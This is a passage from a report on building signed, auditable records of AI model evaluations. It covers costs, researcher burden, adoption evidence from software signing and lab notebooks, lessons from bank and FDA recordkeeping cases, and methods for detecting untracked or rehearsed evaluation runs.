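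Hashing a checkpoint can delay training, which is expensive if GPUs sit idle. If a training run saves a 1 TB checkpoint every hour and pauses for eight minutes to hash it, the pauses take up about 13% of the time. Hashing the saved copy on a separate machine while training continues nearly eliminates the delay. An evaluation can also begin before the hash is ready, provided the system doesn't sign the result until it has the hash and has confirmed that the files didn't change in between.

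The signing service can easily handle a million runs a year, which is about one every 32 seconds. In Kao's test, one core signed 35,000 records a second. Outages are a bigger concern. If the service were available 99.5% of the time, which is Sigstore's target for its public log, about 5,000 of the million runs would finish while it was down. The company can run a second copy of the service, but both copies need access to the signing key, which gives a thief another place to steal it from.

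Everyday runs can continue during an outage and send their records afterwards, so engineers only need to respond urgently when a gating evaluation is waiting. The team should also test how its software handles failures. After a failed upload, the ar-io plugin retries twice by default and then lets the run continue. But if it can't read the run's files to hash them, it raises an error, which could stop a script at the end of a long evaluation unless the script catches it.

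### The danger of keeping transcripts in one place

A central store of transcripts would include working attacks from hacking evaluations and possibly dangerous biological instructions. Someone who broke in could steal years of this material at once. If the store also held each task's result, the thief could quickly find the attacks that worked.

The company should therefore keep the records and the transcripts under separate permissions. Most staff who check scores or count attempts never need to open a transcript. Encrypting each transcript with its own key limits the damage from one stolen key. With 100 transcripts per run, the system would create 100 million keys a year. The keys would take up only about 3 GB, but anyone who stole them and the encrypted files could read everything. If the company lost the keys, nobody could read the transcripts.

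It would be better to keep transcripts in separate write-once stores, one for each kind of hazardous material, than to leave them with the teams that produced them. Both arrangements avoid creating one large target, but a team that kept its own transcripts could delete evidence of its own bad results. The stores would be managed by people who don't run the evaluations. Somebody would have to approve access, review the access logs and protect the keys. This work could easily take more staff time than the signing service, and the estimate above doesn't include it.

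### Signing everything or only gating evaluations

Suppose 10,000 of the million runs are gating evaluations. The table compares the cost of covering all the runs with the cost of covering only those.

| | All runs | Gating evaluations only |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts after ten years | 500 TB | 5 TB |
| Standard storage in the tenth year | $138,000 | $1,380 |
| Hashing a 1 TB checkpoint before every run, per year | $83,000 | $830 |
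| Missing or broken records per year, if one run in 1,000 has a problem | 1,000 | 10 |
| Runs that finish during outages each year | 5,000 | 50 |

The company needs the same record format, signing service and log whether it covers every run or only gating evaluations, so narrow coverage saves less on building than it might appear from the table. It saves more staff time by leaving fewer problems to investigate. If each missing or broken record takes half an hour to explain, investigations would take 500 hours a year with every run covered, about a quarter of an engineer's time, and five hours with only gating evaluations covered. Covering every run also means connecting every team's tools, including unusual scripts that a few people use.

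Narrow coverage also has a drawback, because somebody has to decide in advance which runs count as gating evaluations. If an everyday test later turns out to matter, the company can't go back and create a record from the time. Old transcripts can also become important unexpectedly, as Anthropic's did in 2026.

The company would probably get the best value by signing a small record of every run, including the hashes of its transcripts, and applying the expensive measures only to gating evaluations. It could keep everyday transcripts for one year and gating transcripts for ten. Standard storage would then cost about $15,000 in the tenth year instead of $138,000. The launcher would hash the checkpoint again only before gating evaluations. Engineers would investigate every missing record from gating evaluations, but could check just a sample of those from everyday runs.

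## What it asks of researchers and how to lighten the burden

A computer can sign a record almost instantly, but people take much longer to fill in a form. If researchers spent 15 seconds on a form for each of a million runs a year, they would spend about 4,200 hours, the working time of two full-time employees. People who resent a form also tend to fill it in carelessly, so a heavier burden can make the records worse.

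### A day with a badly built system

Suppose that R. Lind, who authorized attempt 5 in the invented example, was also the engineer who stopped attempt 3 on November 10, and that the company's recording system leaves most of the work to researchers.

At 9 a.m., Lind launches attempt 3 and waits eight minutes while the launcher hashes the 1 TB checkpoint. Twenty tasks in, Lind notices that the model has no network scanner and stops the run. The launcher won't start attempt 4 until Lind explains what went wrong. Lind had copied an old settings file, which is slightly embarrassing to admit in a signed log that may still be kept after Lind leaves the job.

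Attempt 4 then stops with the message "signature invalid". Lind's signing key expired that morning, but the message doesn't include the cause, and a colleague takes 40 minutes to find it.

While attempt 4 runs, Lind writes a plan for a different evaluation, of how often the model refuses to help with hacking. The form requires a threshold, the number of attempts and a rule for combining the scores. Lind doesn't know what to enter and has to call a meeting, so the plan takes most of the afternoon.

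Lind wonders whether the model would solve more tasks if the prompt described them as a contest. The launcher has a field for the run's purpose and shows a warning that the record will be permanent. Lind isn't sure the idea makes sense, imagines an auditor reading about it in 2031, and decides not to run the experiment.

The afternoon spent on the plan was worthwhile, because the team should settle those questions before it sees any scores. The other delays did little to improve the evidence, and the company lost an experiment because of the last one.

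### What gets people to sign

The largest measurement of signing habits comes from public registries, the websites where developers share software. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2024) checked packages with at least five versions. The table shows their results for 2023.

| Registry | Policy on signing | Files or versions signed | Signatures that were valid |
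|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Mandatory | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (containers) | Optional, with a built-in signing tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python) | Optional until May 2023, then withdrawn | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | Optional | 0.1% | 23.9% |

The mandate got people to sign, while the built-in tool made sure the signatures were valid. Docker Hub has a perfect score partly because its tool doesn't let anyone upload a bad signature, which is a good reason to copy the design. On Maven and PyPI, problems with public keys caused over 99% of the failures. Some of these failures were mild, because Schorlemmer and colleagues counted a signature as invalid if its key had expired by the time they checked, even if the key was valid at signing.

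No registry in the study combined a mandate with a built-in tool. An AI company can do both because it controls the launcher and can refuse unsigned results. It also employs its researchers, while most registries depend on people who can publish elsewhere. The effect of a mandate should therefore carry over fairly well to AI companies.

Appeals to good practice seem to achieve much less. Signing showed no discernible change in any of the registries after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers slipped malicious code into widely used software, or after the government orders that followed. Small changes to a registry's website mattered more. Signing fell on PyPI after the site removed features that encouraged it, and rose on Docker Hub after the site began showing more about where each image came from.

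Getting started also seems to be a large part of the difficulty. On Docker Hub, about 2.5% of all versions were signed, compared with 88% in packages with an earlier signed version. Some of that gap must come from differences between developers who sign and those who don't, so a company shouldn't expect one training session to have the same effect.

Interviews with 18 security practitioners at 13 organizations help explain why signing can become an empty routine (Kalu, Singla and colleagues, 2024, *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*). All 18 signed their final products, but few checked anyone else's signatures. One said that the whole team signed its code changes, but if somebody stopped, "I don't think much would really happen". Ten of the 18 named handling keys as a problem, more than named any other.

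Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, asked about Sigstore, which spares users from managing keys. The two papers appear to draw on largely the same interviews, so they are better treated as one study. Eight of 17 participants praised Sigstore's ease of use, and six of their teams had not signed software before adopting it. The complaints were mostly about scale and privacy. One company needed more signatures than the public service allowed, and several participants disliked having details of their work in a public log. Running a private copy solves both problems, but only two participants had managed to set one up.

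Many of these participants work on signing tools or were recruited through the study researchers' contacts, so they probably know more about signing than a typical AI researcher and like it better. If even they struggled with private installations, an AI company should give that job to a dedicated team so that its researchers don't have to deal with it.

### Lessons from electronic lab notebooks

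Electronic lab notebooks are a closer match in one way, because scientists use them to record unfinished work. Interest in them has not always led to use. In one academic survey described in the review *Electronic lab notebooks*, 98% of respondents knew about them and 76% were strongly interested, but only 11% worked in a group that used one.

Pilot results can also be too optimistic. *Implementing an institution-wide electronic lab notebook initiative* (Foster, Whipple and Rios, 2022) describes a voluntary rollout at Indiana University's medical school. In the pilot, 67% of those surveyed used the notebook at least half the time, and 73% said it made their lab more efficient. Six months after the full launch, the figures were 50% and 53%. Only 21 people completed the first survey and 60 the second, so chance could explain the drop, but a drop is also expected when a tool spreads from volunteers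 to everyone else. Supporting 829 accounts took about one and a half full-time posts, and a company should add this kind of support to its engineering budget.

University Medicine Halle in Germany surveyed its researchers while it was introducing a notebook. *Digital transformation in laboratory documentation* (Jäger, Zagrodnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that 90% of the 52 respondents with experience of documentation named user-friendliness as a deciding factor in switching, while only 25% named cost. Introductory courses were wanted by 71%. After an eight-month pilot and 22 months of rollout, the system had 237 users in 32 teams.

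A federal mandate barred the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from using new paper notebooks after June 2024. NIH's *Electronic Lab Notebooks (ELNs)* (2024) reports that the agency gave all its labs access to two commercial products, one for general use and one for chemistry. Providing ready-made tools alongside the rule was sensible, though the announcement gives no figures for how well it worked.

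### What the launcher can take over

Automatic capture doesn't depend on researchers remembering to log. Manual calls let them add information that a launcher can't capture, such as why they changed a prompt. Many also like the control. *Machine learning experiment management tools* (Idowu, Osman and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 81 machine-learning practitioners in which 63% of responses favored tracking through calls in a script, compared with 26% for typed commands.

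The launcher can record the facts, so the company needs to ask people only for reasons. The company should add this recording to the launcher researchers already use. *MLXP* (2024), a paper on a lightweight tracking tool, notes that popular trackers such as MLflow typically can't submit jobs to a cluster's scheduler, and that those with this feature often make people learn a new submission tool.

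Most of Lind's problems then have simple fixes:

| What held Lind up | A better design |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the checkpoint's hash | Hash the checkpoint when training saves it, and repeat the hash in the background during a gating evaluation |
| The expired key | Keep the key in the signing service, and have the launcher check each signature and retry |
| Explaining attempt 3 | Offer a short list of reasons, such as "wrong settings", with room for an optional sentence |
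| Writing the plan | Start from a copy of the last similar plan and highlight the fields that need a decision |
| Declaring a purpose | Treat every run as exploratory unless the researcher selects a signed plan |

The main work left to researchers should be deciding what score would be dangerous and whether an attempt was invalid, which the launcher can't do for them. These decisions arise only in gating evaluations. If each of 10,000 gating runs a year took a researcher five minutes, the total would be about 830 hours, a fifth of the time needed to fill in a 15-second form for every run, gating or not.

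### A free space for exploration

Researchers need an exploratory space where they can try things without writing a plan or explaining failures. The launcher would still sign a small record of each run, but the researcher would have nothing to fill in. This space also helps the formal evaluation. In Attempt 3, for example, Lind would probably have found the missing scanner by first trying two tasks in the exploratory space.

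The free space needs a strict rule for promoting work to a gating evaluation. Researchers should be able to reuse the setup from an exploratory run but not its score. Lind can copy the prompt, tools and tasks into a signed plan, but the team then has to run the evaluation again. Otherwise, people could run a test 20 times in the free space and promote the run they liked best.

An exploratory score should never count in favor of a release, but it can count against one. If the model solves 60% of the hacking tasks in an exploratory run, the company should be free to hold back the release or order a gating evaluation at once.

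A team could still rehearse the whole test in the exploratory space before signing its plan. To expose this, the launcher should automatically add to each plan the number of earlier exploratory runs that used the same checkpoint and dataset. A few short runs would look like ordinary debugging, but four complete runs of all 100 tasks would give an auditor reason to ask what the team already knew. A team could disguise a rehearsal by slightly changing the dataset, so the auditor should also look for long runs on the same checkpoint.

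The amount of detail can rise with the stakes:

| Level | Typical use | What the launcher records | What the researcher adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Debugging and trying out ideas | Account, times, outcome, and hashes of the checkpoint, code, dataset and transcripts | Nothing |
| Shared | A result for a paper or an internal report | The same, plus settings and scores | One sentence on the purpose |
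| Gating | A decision to train further, use or release a model | The full evaluation record | The plan, and reasons for stopping or discarding an attempt |

Keita and Homan also propose levels of detail, mainly to reassure companies that don't want to reveal their hardware or internal systems. Their lowest level requires only the final metrics, timestamps, software framework versions and random seeds. That may be enough for a conference paper, but an auditor couldn't use it to identify which checkpoint a company had tested.

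Every extra level gives people something new to argue about, so three is probably enough. A small company could drop the middle one.

### Giving researchers something in return

Researchers will accept a recording system more readily if it also helps them find their own work. Idowu and colleagues tested how much a tracker helps with this by giving about six hours of machine-learning tasks to 15 software-engineering students who had never used one. Each student trained small models with Neptune, which has a web dashboard; with DVC, which relies mainly on typed commands; and with no tracker, using whatever notes or file names they liked. The students then answered factual questions about their earlier runs.

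| Condition | Questions attempted | Wrong answers among those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Neptune | 98% | 7% |
| DVC | 96% | 29% |
| No tracker | 84% | 48% |

Neptune's error rate was significantly lower than the other two rates, but the difference between DVC and no tracker could have been due to chance. Storing the data may therefore not help people much unless they can search it easily. The experiment was small, and the students' models were far simpler than an AI company's. But researchers at such a company have many more runs to track, so good search could help them even more.

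Evaluation records already contain the information needed for such a search. Lind could ask for every run on a checkpoint, compare attempts 4 and 5 task by task, or restart an old run with the same settings. The system could also draft the methods section of a safety report. In the Halle survey, 83% of respondents wanted their data easier to find, while 17% wanted it more accurate. A company may therefore win over more people by promising better search than better evidence.

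### The worry that permanent logging discourages research

Exploratory safety research depends on trying many ideas quickly, most of which fail. A researcher who makes 200 short test runs in a day and waits three seconds for each anchor would lose ten minutes and some concentration. Safety researchers also deliberately do things that look bad out of context, such as training a model to deceive people so they can test whether a monitor catches it. If they expect a stranger to read the record years later, they may choose safer-looking experiments.

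Jäger and colleagues report that several respondents thought electronic records could expose their ongoing work to outside monitoring. Some trackers store files in a form nobody can change, and a few practitioners surveyed by Idowu and colleagues listed this as a limitation. But neither study measured whether people did less or different research as a result.

The usual reply is that the launcher can handle the extra work. Keita and Homan accept that any new requirement adds some friction, but compare theirs to adding a logging library. This answers the complaint about time well, particularly if the launcher anchors exploratory runs in batches so that nobody has to wait.

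It doesn't answer the worry about being watched. Automatic capture could even make that worse, because researchers can no longer leave a run out. The company has to address it by limiting what is permanent and who can see it:

- The signed record of an exploratory run should contain no titles, notes or other free text.
- The company should delete exploratory transcripts after a year unless somebody has a reason to keep them.
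- Only the researcher's team should be able to open the files, and auditors should need a stated reason.
- Managers should promise in writing not to use exploratory records in performance reviews.

With these limits, the permanent record of Lind's contest idea would show that Lind ran five tasks on a certain checkpoint at 4 p.m. It would contain the hash of the prompt but not the prompt itself. Some researchers will dislike even that, and the company may also want to avoid records for fear of lawsuits. But an auditor needs at least this much to detect a rehearsal, so the company shouldn't record less.

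### Rolling it out

For conferences, Keita and Homan propose making signed records voluntary, then expected and finally required, over three to eight years. A conference has to persuade thousands of independent research groups. A company with one launcher could plausibly finish within a year of building the system:

1. **Measure first.** For a month, record how long runs take to start, how many exploratory runs people make and how often jobs fail. Without these figures, nobody can tell later whether the system slowed anyone down.
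2. **Sign in the background.** The launcher signs every run but asks for nothing, and runs continue if signing fails. Engineers fix the failures before researchers have to care about them.
3. **Try out plans with two teams.** One should be a team of volunteers. The other should be a team that doubts the idea, because Indiana's experience suggests that volunteers alone may give too hopeful a result.
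4. **Require plans for new gating evaluations.** The launcher refuses to start one without a signed plan. Teams can request exemptions, which the system records and which expire after a month.
5. **Require signed records for release decisions.** The release process checks the signatures automatically, so signing doesn't become a routine that nobody verifies.

Companies that hire auditors by the end of December 2026 won't be able to finish these steps first. They should start signing the logs of gating evaluations immediately, by hand if necessary.

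The company also needs measures that would reveal trouble early. The warning levels below are starting points rather than findings from research.

| Measure | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Failed signatures | More than 1 in 1,000 runs | An unreliable signing service or bad key handling |
| Time added per run | More than 1% of the run's length for one run in 20 | Short tests are waiting for hashes or anchors |
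| Time to write a plan | Still rising after a team's third plan | The form asks for too much |
| Exploratory runs per researcher | A fall of 10% or more from the first month | People are holding back or working elsewhere |
| Reasons for stopped attempts | Most are "other" or identical | People are filling in the form without thinking |
| Exemption requests | Many from one team | The system doesn't fit that team's work |
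| Searches of past runs | Few after three months | Researchers are getting little in return |

The number of accounts is a poor measure of success. Foster and colleagues found that their notebook's statistics counted both logging in and adding data as "activity", so they couldn't tell who was really using it. Averages can also mislead by hiding long delays to short tests.

If a measure stays at its warning level for two weeks, the company should stop adding teams until engineers have found the cause. It should also be suspicious if nobody requests an exemption. The system may suit everyone, or some researchers may have decided that bypassing it is easier than asking.

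## Keeping sensitive work from moving to untracked tools

A stricter recording system can leave a less complete history if people respond by working somewhere else. Suppose a company makes 1,000 evaluation runs in a month and 20 produce alarming results. An ordinary tracker holds all 1,000, though somebody could edit them. The company then introduces permanent signed records, and researchers move 50 runs to private scripts, including 15 of the alarming ones. The signed history now contains 950 runs, all with valid signatures, but only five alarming results, so the alarming share has dropped from 2% to about 0.5%.

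It is unclear how often AI researchers move sensitive work to untracked tools. Regulators have found similar behavior at banks and drug laboratories, where the rules on records are older and much stricter.

### Why people avoid the record

Most untracked runs probably happen because they are more convenient. For example, someone who wants to try a prompt may use a script on a laptop because the launcher takes four minutes to start. A faster launcher and the exploratory space described earlier should fix this, whereas threatening punishment would not remove the delay.

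Some teams want to protect a new method, such as a cheaper way to train a model. Even the name of a dataset could reveal the method to colleagues who might leave for a competitor, so these teams need a tracker that fewer people can read.

Other people fear lawsuits and disclosure. A company's lawyers may advise researchers to write down less, because a court could order the company to hand over its records. Limiting who can open the tracker doesn't prevent such an order, so this problem needs legal protection and clear rules about what goes into a record.

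Security rules can also keep work off the main tracker. A bioweapons evaluation may have to run on an isolated network that can't reach the tracker or a public log. The researchers then need a recording system inside that network.

Finally, someone may want to hide a bad result. Keita and Homan cite a review of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or modifying data at least once, while 14% reported seeing a colleague falsify data. The surveys covered scientists in general and relied on them to answer honestly, so they give only a rough idea of the risk at an AI company. They do suggest that colleagues often know about falsification. Access controls, detection and penalties matter most here, because making the tool easier to use won't stop someone who is hiding a result.

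A missing record looks the same whichever of these reasons explains it, so the company has to find out why it is missing before deciding what to do.

### Business messages on private phones

US financial firms must keep their employees' written messages about certain business. For years, bankers and traders also discussed business by text and WhatsApp on their own phones, and their employers kept no copy. From fiscal year 2022, the SEC's previous leadership brought 95 cases over these "off-channel" messages and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, fined 27 institutions another $1.237 billion between December 2021 and September 2024 (CFTC, 2024).

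The first big case began by chance, while Commission staff were investigating some of JPMorgan's trading. They had demanded certain messages from the bank, and a third party then gave them messages showing that JPMorgan traders had been texting each other or outsiders about business. The bank should have handed over some of those texts itself. When the staff raised this, JPMorgan told them it knew the practice was widespread (CFTC, 2021).

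JPMorgan paid $75 million to that commission and $125 million to the SEC. Its policies had banned the practice, but the supervisors responsible for enforcing them used their own phones too. The SEC reported in *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures and Agrees to Pay $125 Million* (2021) that its investigators had lost access to evidence for long periods, and in some instances permanently.

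The SEC then opened investigations at other firms and invited them to report themselves. In September 2022, 16 firms agreed to pay the SEC more than $1.1 billion. The firms had collected messages from the personal devices of a sample of senior and junior staff, according to Funds Society's *SEC Charges 16 Wall Street Firms with Widespread Recordkeeping Failures*. The same month, the derivatives regulator ordered 11 institutions to pay more than $710 million (CFTC, 2022). Global Relay's *CFTC fines two firms for firm-wide use of unapproved comms* reports that in a later investigation of two firms, everyone whose device was sampled had broken their firm's policy.

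At first, the settlements forced firms to change how they worked. Between 2021 and 2024, 77 member firms of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, settled with the SEC. According to Cook and Ruppert's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements*, these firms had to hire an independent consultant, adopt the consultant's recommendations and tell the SEC when they disciplined employees over off-channel messages. The consultant had to check the firm's progress a year later.

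Regulatory pressure has since eased. In January 2025, 12 firms settled for a total of just over $63 million, and most didn't have to hire a consultant. The derivatives regulator later settled several cases for $500,000 each, according to Steptoe's *CFTC Settles First Compliance-Related Charges with Swap Dealers, Futures Commission Merchants*. The SEC's current leadership calls the earlier cases a misallocation of resources and says no direct harm to investors was identified in them. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026), the agency planned as of July 2026 to propose two changes to its recordkeeping rules in October. One would clarify or remove a vague test for which messages brokers must keep. Hoyle's *FINRA Is Still Following Off-Channel Enforcement Even If the SEC Isn’t Leading* (2026) points out that FINRA still penalizes firms. Hoyle works for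 a company that sells message archiving, and so has an interest in firms worrying about enforcement.

The fines don't show how many bankers stopped texting about business. For an AI company, the clearest lesson is that a written policy achieves little if managers ignore it. Checking a sample of actual activity revealed far more than the firms' own archives did.

The comparison with AI evaluations is weak in several ways. A text message has a recipient, so a second copy often exists outside the firm, as in the JPMorgan case, while an evaluation may leave no copy with anyone else. Financial regulators could also demand documents under long-standing laws, whereas much of the demand for AI evaluation records comes from voluntary commitments. But a bank can't easily monitor its employees' phones, while an AI company owns or rents the machines that run its models. A frontier model is far too large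 to run on a phone, so using one normally leaves traces on systems the company can check.

### Unofficial tests in drug laboratories

Drug makers often test their products with chromatography, which separates a sample into its ingredients so that a technician can measure them. Before the official test, the technician may do preparation runs to check that the instrument is working. Some laboratories used these runs to test a sample of the actual drug and learn unofficially whether the batch would pass.

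In August 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stated that these "trial injections" are never appropriate, according to *FDA Adds New Q&As to Lab Controls Section of CGMP Guidance* (Brennan, 2019). Brennan reports that the agency had sent companies warning letters about them, which are formal notices of significant violations that the FDA expects a company to correct. In the letters, the FDA objected to both the trial tests and the laboratories' habit of storing the results separately from the reported ones. An inspector who read only the official results would have had no reason to suspect that the laboratory already knew the result from a trial test.

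The FDA's general advice on this subject is in *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018). CGMP, or current good manufacturing practice, is the set of rules that drug makers must follow. The FDA had published a draft in April 2016, after data problems became a growing reason for blocking companies' products at the border. According to Citeline's *FDA Collates GMP Data Integrity Advice Into Draft Guidance*, a basic principle of the draft is that a company must keep any data it generates to meet a manufacturing rule. A laboratory therefore can't decide after seeing a result that the test was only practice.

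The FDA's draft guidance also warned that the agency would treat the use of actual samples in preparation runs as a violation if the purpose was to disguise testing, according to FDAnews' *Draft Guidance Seeks to Clarify Basics of Data Integrity*. Companies had to investigate reports of tampering fully within their documented quality system rather than informally. The agency also suggested that they check the whole workflow, because a reliable instrument is little help if people can keep results out of the record.

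A close equivalent in AI would be privately running all 100 hacking tasks before signing the plan. But an AI company can't copy the FDA's ban on trial tests. A drug laboratory tests a finished product with an established method against a fixed specification, so it has little need to experiment on the batch it is about to release. AI researchers are often still working out how to measure a dangerous ability, so they need the recorded trial runs that the exploratory space allows.

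Drug regulators also have an advantage in enforcement. FDA inspectors can visit a factory and examine the computer attached to an instrument, while outside auditors of AI companies mostly see what the company agrees to show them. An engineer can also copy a model to a new machine much more easily than a laboratory can set up a second instrument.

### Matching jobs to records

Reconciliation lets a company search for untracked runs without relying on anyone to confess. It compares the signed records with logs that other systems keep for their own purposes:

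1. **Set the scope.** Choose a period, such as a month, and a list of protected checkpoints, which only approved accounts can load. The list should include every unreleased model that is awaiting a gating evaluation.
2. **List the jobs.** Find every job that loaded a protected checkpoint or called an internal model. The storage system logs who read the files, the compute scheduler logs how long each job ran, and the model servers log who sent questions.
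3. **Match jobs to records.** The launcher should add the scheduler's job ID to every evaluation record so that software can match them exactly. Matching by account and time is less reliable, because one person may run several jobs at once.
4. **Check the other direction.** Look for records that have no job. A signed score without any sign of computation may be an invention.
5. **Explain what is left.** Sort the unmatched jobs using evidence other than their owners' word.
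6. **Investigate the remainder.** Sign a note of each finding and add it to the log, so that the next auditor can see what the company concluded.

People outside the evaluation teams should keep the logs used in step 2. The company should also anchor a hash of those logs every day, or an administrator could delete a job from the scheduler's history as easily as a run from the tracker. Many companies delete such logs after a few weeks, so reconciling them once a year would be too late.

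Suppose the developer in the invented example does this for November 2026. It finds 10,000 jobs and matches 9,700 to evaluation records. Investigators can explain 270 of the other 300.

| Unmatched jobs | Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | Engineers were compressing or converting a model | The jobs produced new model files and no transcripts |
| 70 | The scheduler restarted an attempt that already had a record | The scheduler's log links the new job to the old one |
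| 50 | The storage team was making backups or checking hashes | The jobs ran under the storage team's account and used no GPU |
| 30 | The signing service was down | The missing records arrived later and fit the jobs |
| 30 | None yet | |

The investigators start with the longest of the last 30 jobs and with any that used a checkpoint awaiting release. They find that 22 of the 30 were sessions of a few minutes by new employees who didn't know about the launcher, and that five came from a contractor's account.

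On November 5, the other three loaded checkpoint a94f, the one used in the hacking evaluation. Each ran for more than six hours, about as long as attempt 5. The team signed its plan the next day, setting the danger threshold at 40%.

These jobs may have been complete rehearsals. If the logs show 100 separate conversations in each, the investigators should ask for the transcripts and scores, because the team may have chosen the threshold after learning what the model could do. The jobs could also have an innocent explanation, such as testing how fast the new checkpoint ran, but then the team should be able to produce the speed measurements.

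The overall match rate of 97% is a poor measure of whether sensitive work has moved to untracked tools. If the team had hidden all seven official attempts, the rate would have fallen by only 0.07 percentage points. A company should therefore report separately on jobs that used checkpoints awaiting a release decision.

#### False alarms

If each of the 300 unmatched jobs took half an hour to explain, the company would spend 150 hours a month on them, nearly one employee's working time. Automatic rules can clear most of the routine cases. If they cleared the 270 jobs in the table, people would need only 15 hours a month to explain the other 30.

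A real evaluation could also go unnoticed if it matches any of these rules. The rules should use facts that a researcher can't set, such as the account and the files a job produced, rather than the job's name. Investigators should also check some of the cleared jobs by hand. If ten of the 270 explanations were false, a random sample of 30 would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of them.

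Most people who are asked about an unmatched job will have done nothing wrong, so the first message should just ask what the job was for. If it reads like an accusation, researchers will defend themselves when they could be explaining a fault in the launcher.

### Small tests and outside contractors

The full hacking evaluation could produce 50 million tokens, so it would be easy to spot in the computing logs. A test of 20 questions about dangerous chemistry might produce only a few thousand tokens and look like an ordinary conversation with the model. Tests of smaller models leave even less evidence, because one machine can run them without the shared cluster.

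Logs from the model servers can help with some of these cases. Software can flag logged questions that are exact copies of those in the company's known test sets, though it won't recognize newly written ones. Searching every conversation more closely might find a few more tests, but employees would have good reason to feel watched, and some would stop using the internal model for legitimate work.

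The company should accept that it will miss some small tests and tell its auditor roughly how large a missed test could be. These gaps matter less for a gating evaluation, because a company normally needs many tasks to support a release decision. They are more serious when a single answer would be alarming, such as working instructions for a weapon, and the company may then depend on the person who saw the answer to report it.

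Outside contractors create a different gap in the records. If a contractor tests a model over the internet, the developer's logs show the calls but not the scores. If the contractor runs a copy of the weights on its own machines, the developer may have no logs of the test at all. A developer could also give an evaluation to a contractor specifically to keep it out of the developer's own tracking system.

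Contracts should require the contractor to sign a record of every attempt, including those that crashed, and to use separate credentials for each evaluation. The developer can then match its own call logs to the contractor's records. The contractor should send those records directly to the auditor. A contractor that keeps its own signed records can be a strength, because it may have a copy of a result that the developer would rather not keep, just as a third party had JPMorgan's texts.

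Contractors often work for several developers and can't show one client's records to another. Separate logs for each client solve this, though each log then needs its own anchor.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let only recorded launchers load protected checkpoints | Convenience, and concealment by researchers | Platform administrators and holders of outside copies can still avoid it |
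| Provide a restricted tracker that publishes hashes | Secret methods and hazardous material | Teams could use it to hide ordinary bad results |
| Give candid records legal protection | Fear of lawsuits | It needs new law and could shield misconduct |
| Open whistleblower channels | Concealment that several people know about | Someone has to know and be willing to speak |
| Penalize unrecorded gating evaluations | Deliberate concealment | Penalties deter little if detection is unlikely |

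A company should first remove researchers' permission to read the weights of protected checkpoints, leaving that permission only with the launcher's account. The launcher signs its opening record before it loads the model, so researchers can't forget to record a run, and they need an administrator's help to hide one.

AI companies already have a good reason to limit access to unreleased weights, because somebody could steal them, so much of the work may be part of an existing security project. Limiting access mainly burdens researchers who study a model's internal workings and need to use the weights directly. Engineers should connect those researchers' tools to the launcher before removing their direct access. They should also offer temporary direct access for emergencies and record each use in a signed entry.

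### A restricted tracker that still publishes hashes

Sensitive work can have its own tracker that uses the same record format but is open to only a few people. The records and transcripts stay inside it, and only their hashes leave.

Guessing can reveal a score from a plain hash, just as it can reveal a researcher's name. An insider who knew every other field could try all 101 possible scores, so the system should add a long random number before hashing:

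```
published hash = H( record || random 32-byte number )
```

The restricted tracker keeps the random number with the record, and an authorized auditor needs both to check the hash.

The number and timing of the hashes could also reveal sensitive information. For example, a competitor who sees 40 hashes in one night might infer that a new model is ready. To avoid this, the tracker can combine its new records in a Merkle tree and publish one root every hour, even when there are no new records. The auditor should still receive the hash of each gating evaluation as soon as it ends.

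A security officer can carry the hash out of an isolated network by hand. The hash is short enough for the officer to compare it with the screen and confirm that nothing else is leaving, which would take much longer with a 500,000-token transcript.

Teams must not be able to choose the restricted tracker just because a result is embarrassing. Someone outside the team should approve each use before the first attempt, based on written categories of hazard or commercial secrecy. The main auditor should know how many gating evaluations are in the restricted tracker. At least one person independent of the company and authorized to handle the material must be able to read them, or no outsider will ever check the history that the hashes protect.

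### The legal risk of a permanent record

The fear of lawsuits is reasonable. If criminals used the model from the invented example to break into a hospital, and the hospital sued the developer, the hospital's lawyers could ask for the evaluation records. They could find that the model scored 44% the day before it scored the 36% that the company published. The signature and the outside timestamp would make it hard for the company to deny that it had the 44% score before release.

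Deleting the record at that point would make matters worse. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and a court can penalize it if it doesn't. The company therefore needs a way to pause scheduled deletion, including the destruction of the keys to encrypted transcripts.

Companies can reduce the risk without leaving out facts. The signed record should contain settings, scores and reasons for stopping, but no speculation about who is to blame. A researcher who writes "this is terrifying" in a permanent log may regret it, and an auditor would learn more from the transcript. A retention period in the signed plan also helps, because a company can more easily defend deleting records on an old schedule than deleting them the week after a bad score.

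A company that fixed a sensible threshold in advance and followed its plan can use the same records to defend itself. Keita and Homan make a similar argument about honest researchers, whose results currently have no more standing than invented ones because nobody can verify either.

Lawmakers could go further and protect candid analysis, as the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 does for US hospitals. That law generally keeps certain analyses of medical errors that hospitals prepare for specialized safety organizations out of lawsuits, but it doesn't protect patients' original medical records. A similar law for AI could protect a team's frank discussion of why a model did so well at hacking, while leaving the scores and transcripts open to courts and regulators. If the law covered the scores too, a company could hide a dangerous result by calling it safety analysis.

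SIFMA, the financial industry's main US trade association, asks for a different kind of protection in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker-Dealers* (2025). It wants a "safe harbor" that would protect firms with reasonable policies from penalties over missing messages, and it complains that the SEC gave firms no credit for good-faith efforts. SIFMA represents the firms that paid the fines, but it's a fair point that no large organization can prevent every lapse.

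An AI safe harbor shouldn't depend on written policies alone, since JPMorgan had those. It could instead protect a company that checks its jobs against its records every month, gives the results to an auditor and investigates any discrepancies it can't explain. The company would then risk more by not looking for missing records than by finding some.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

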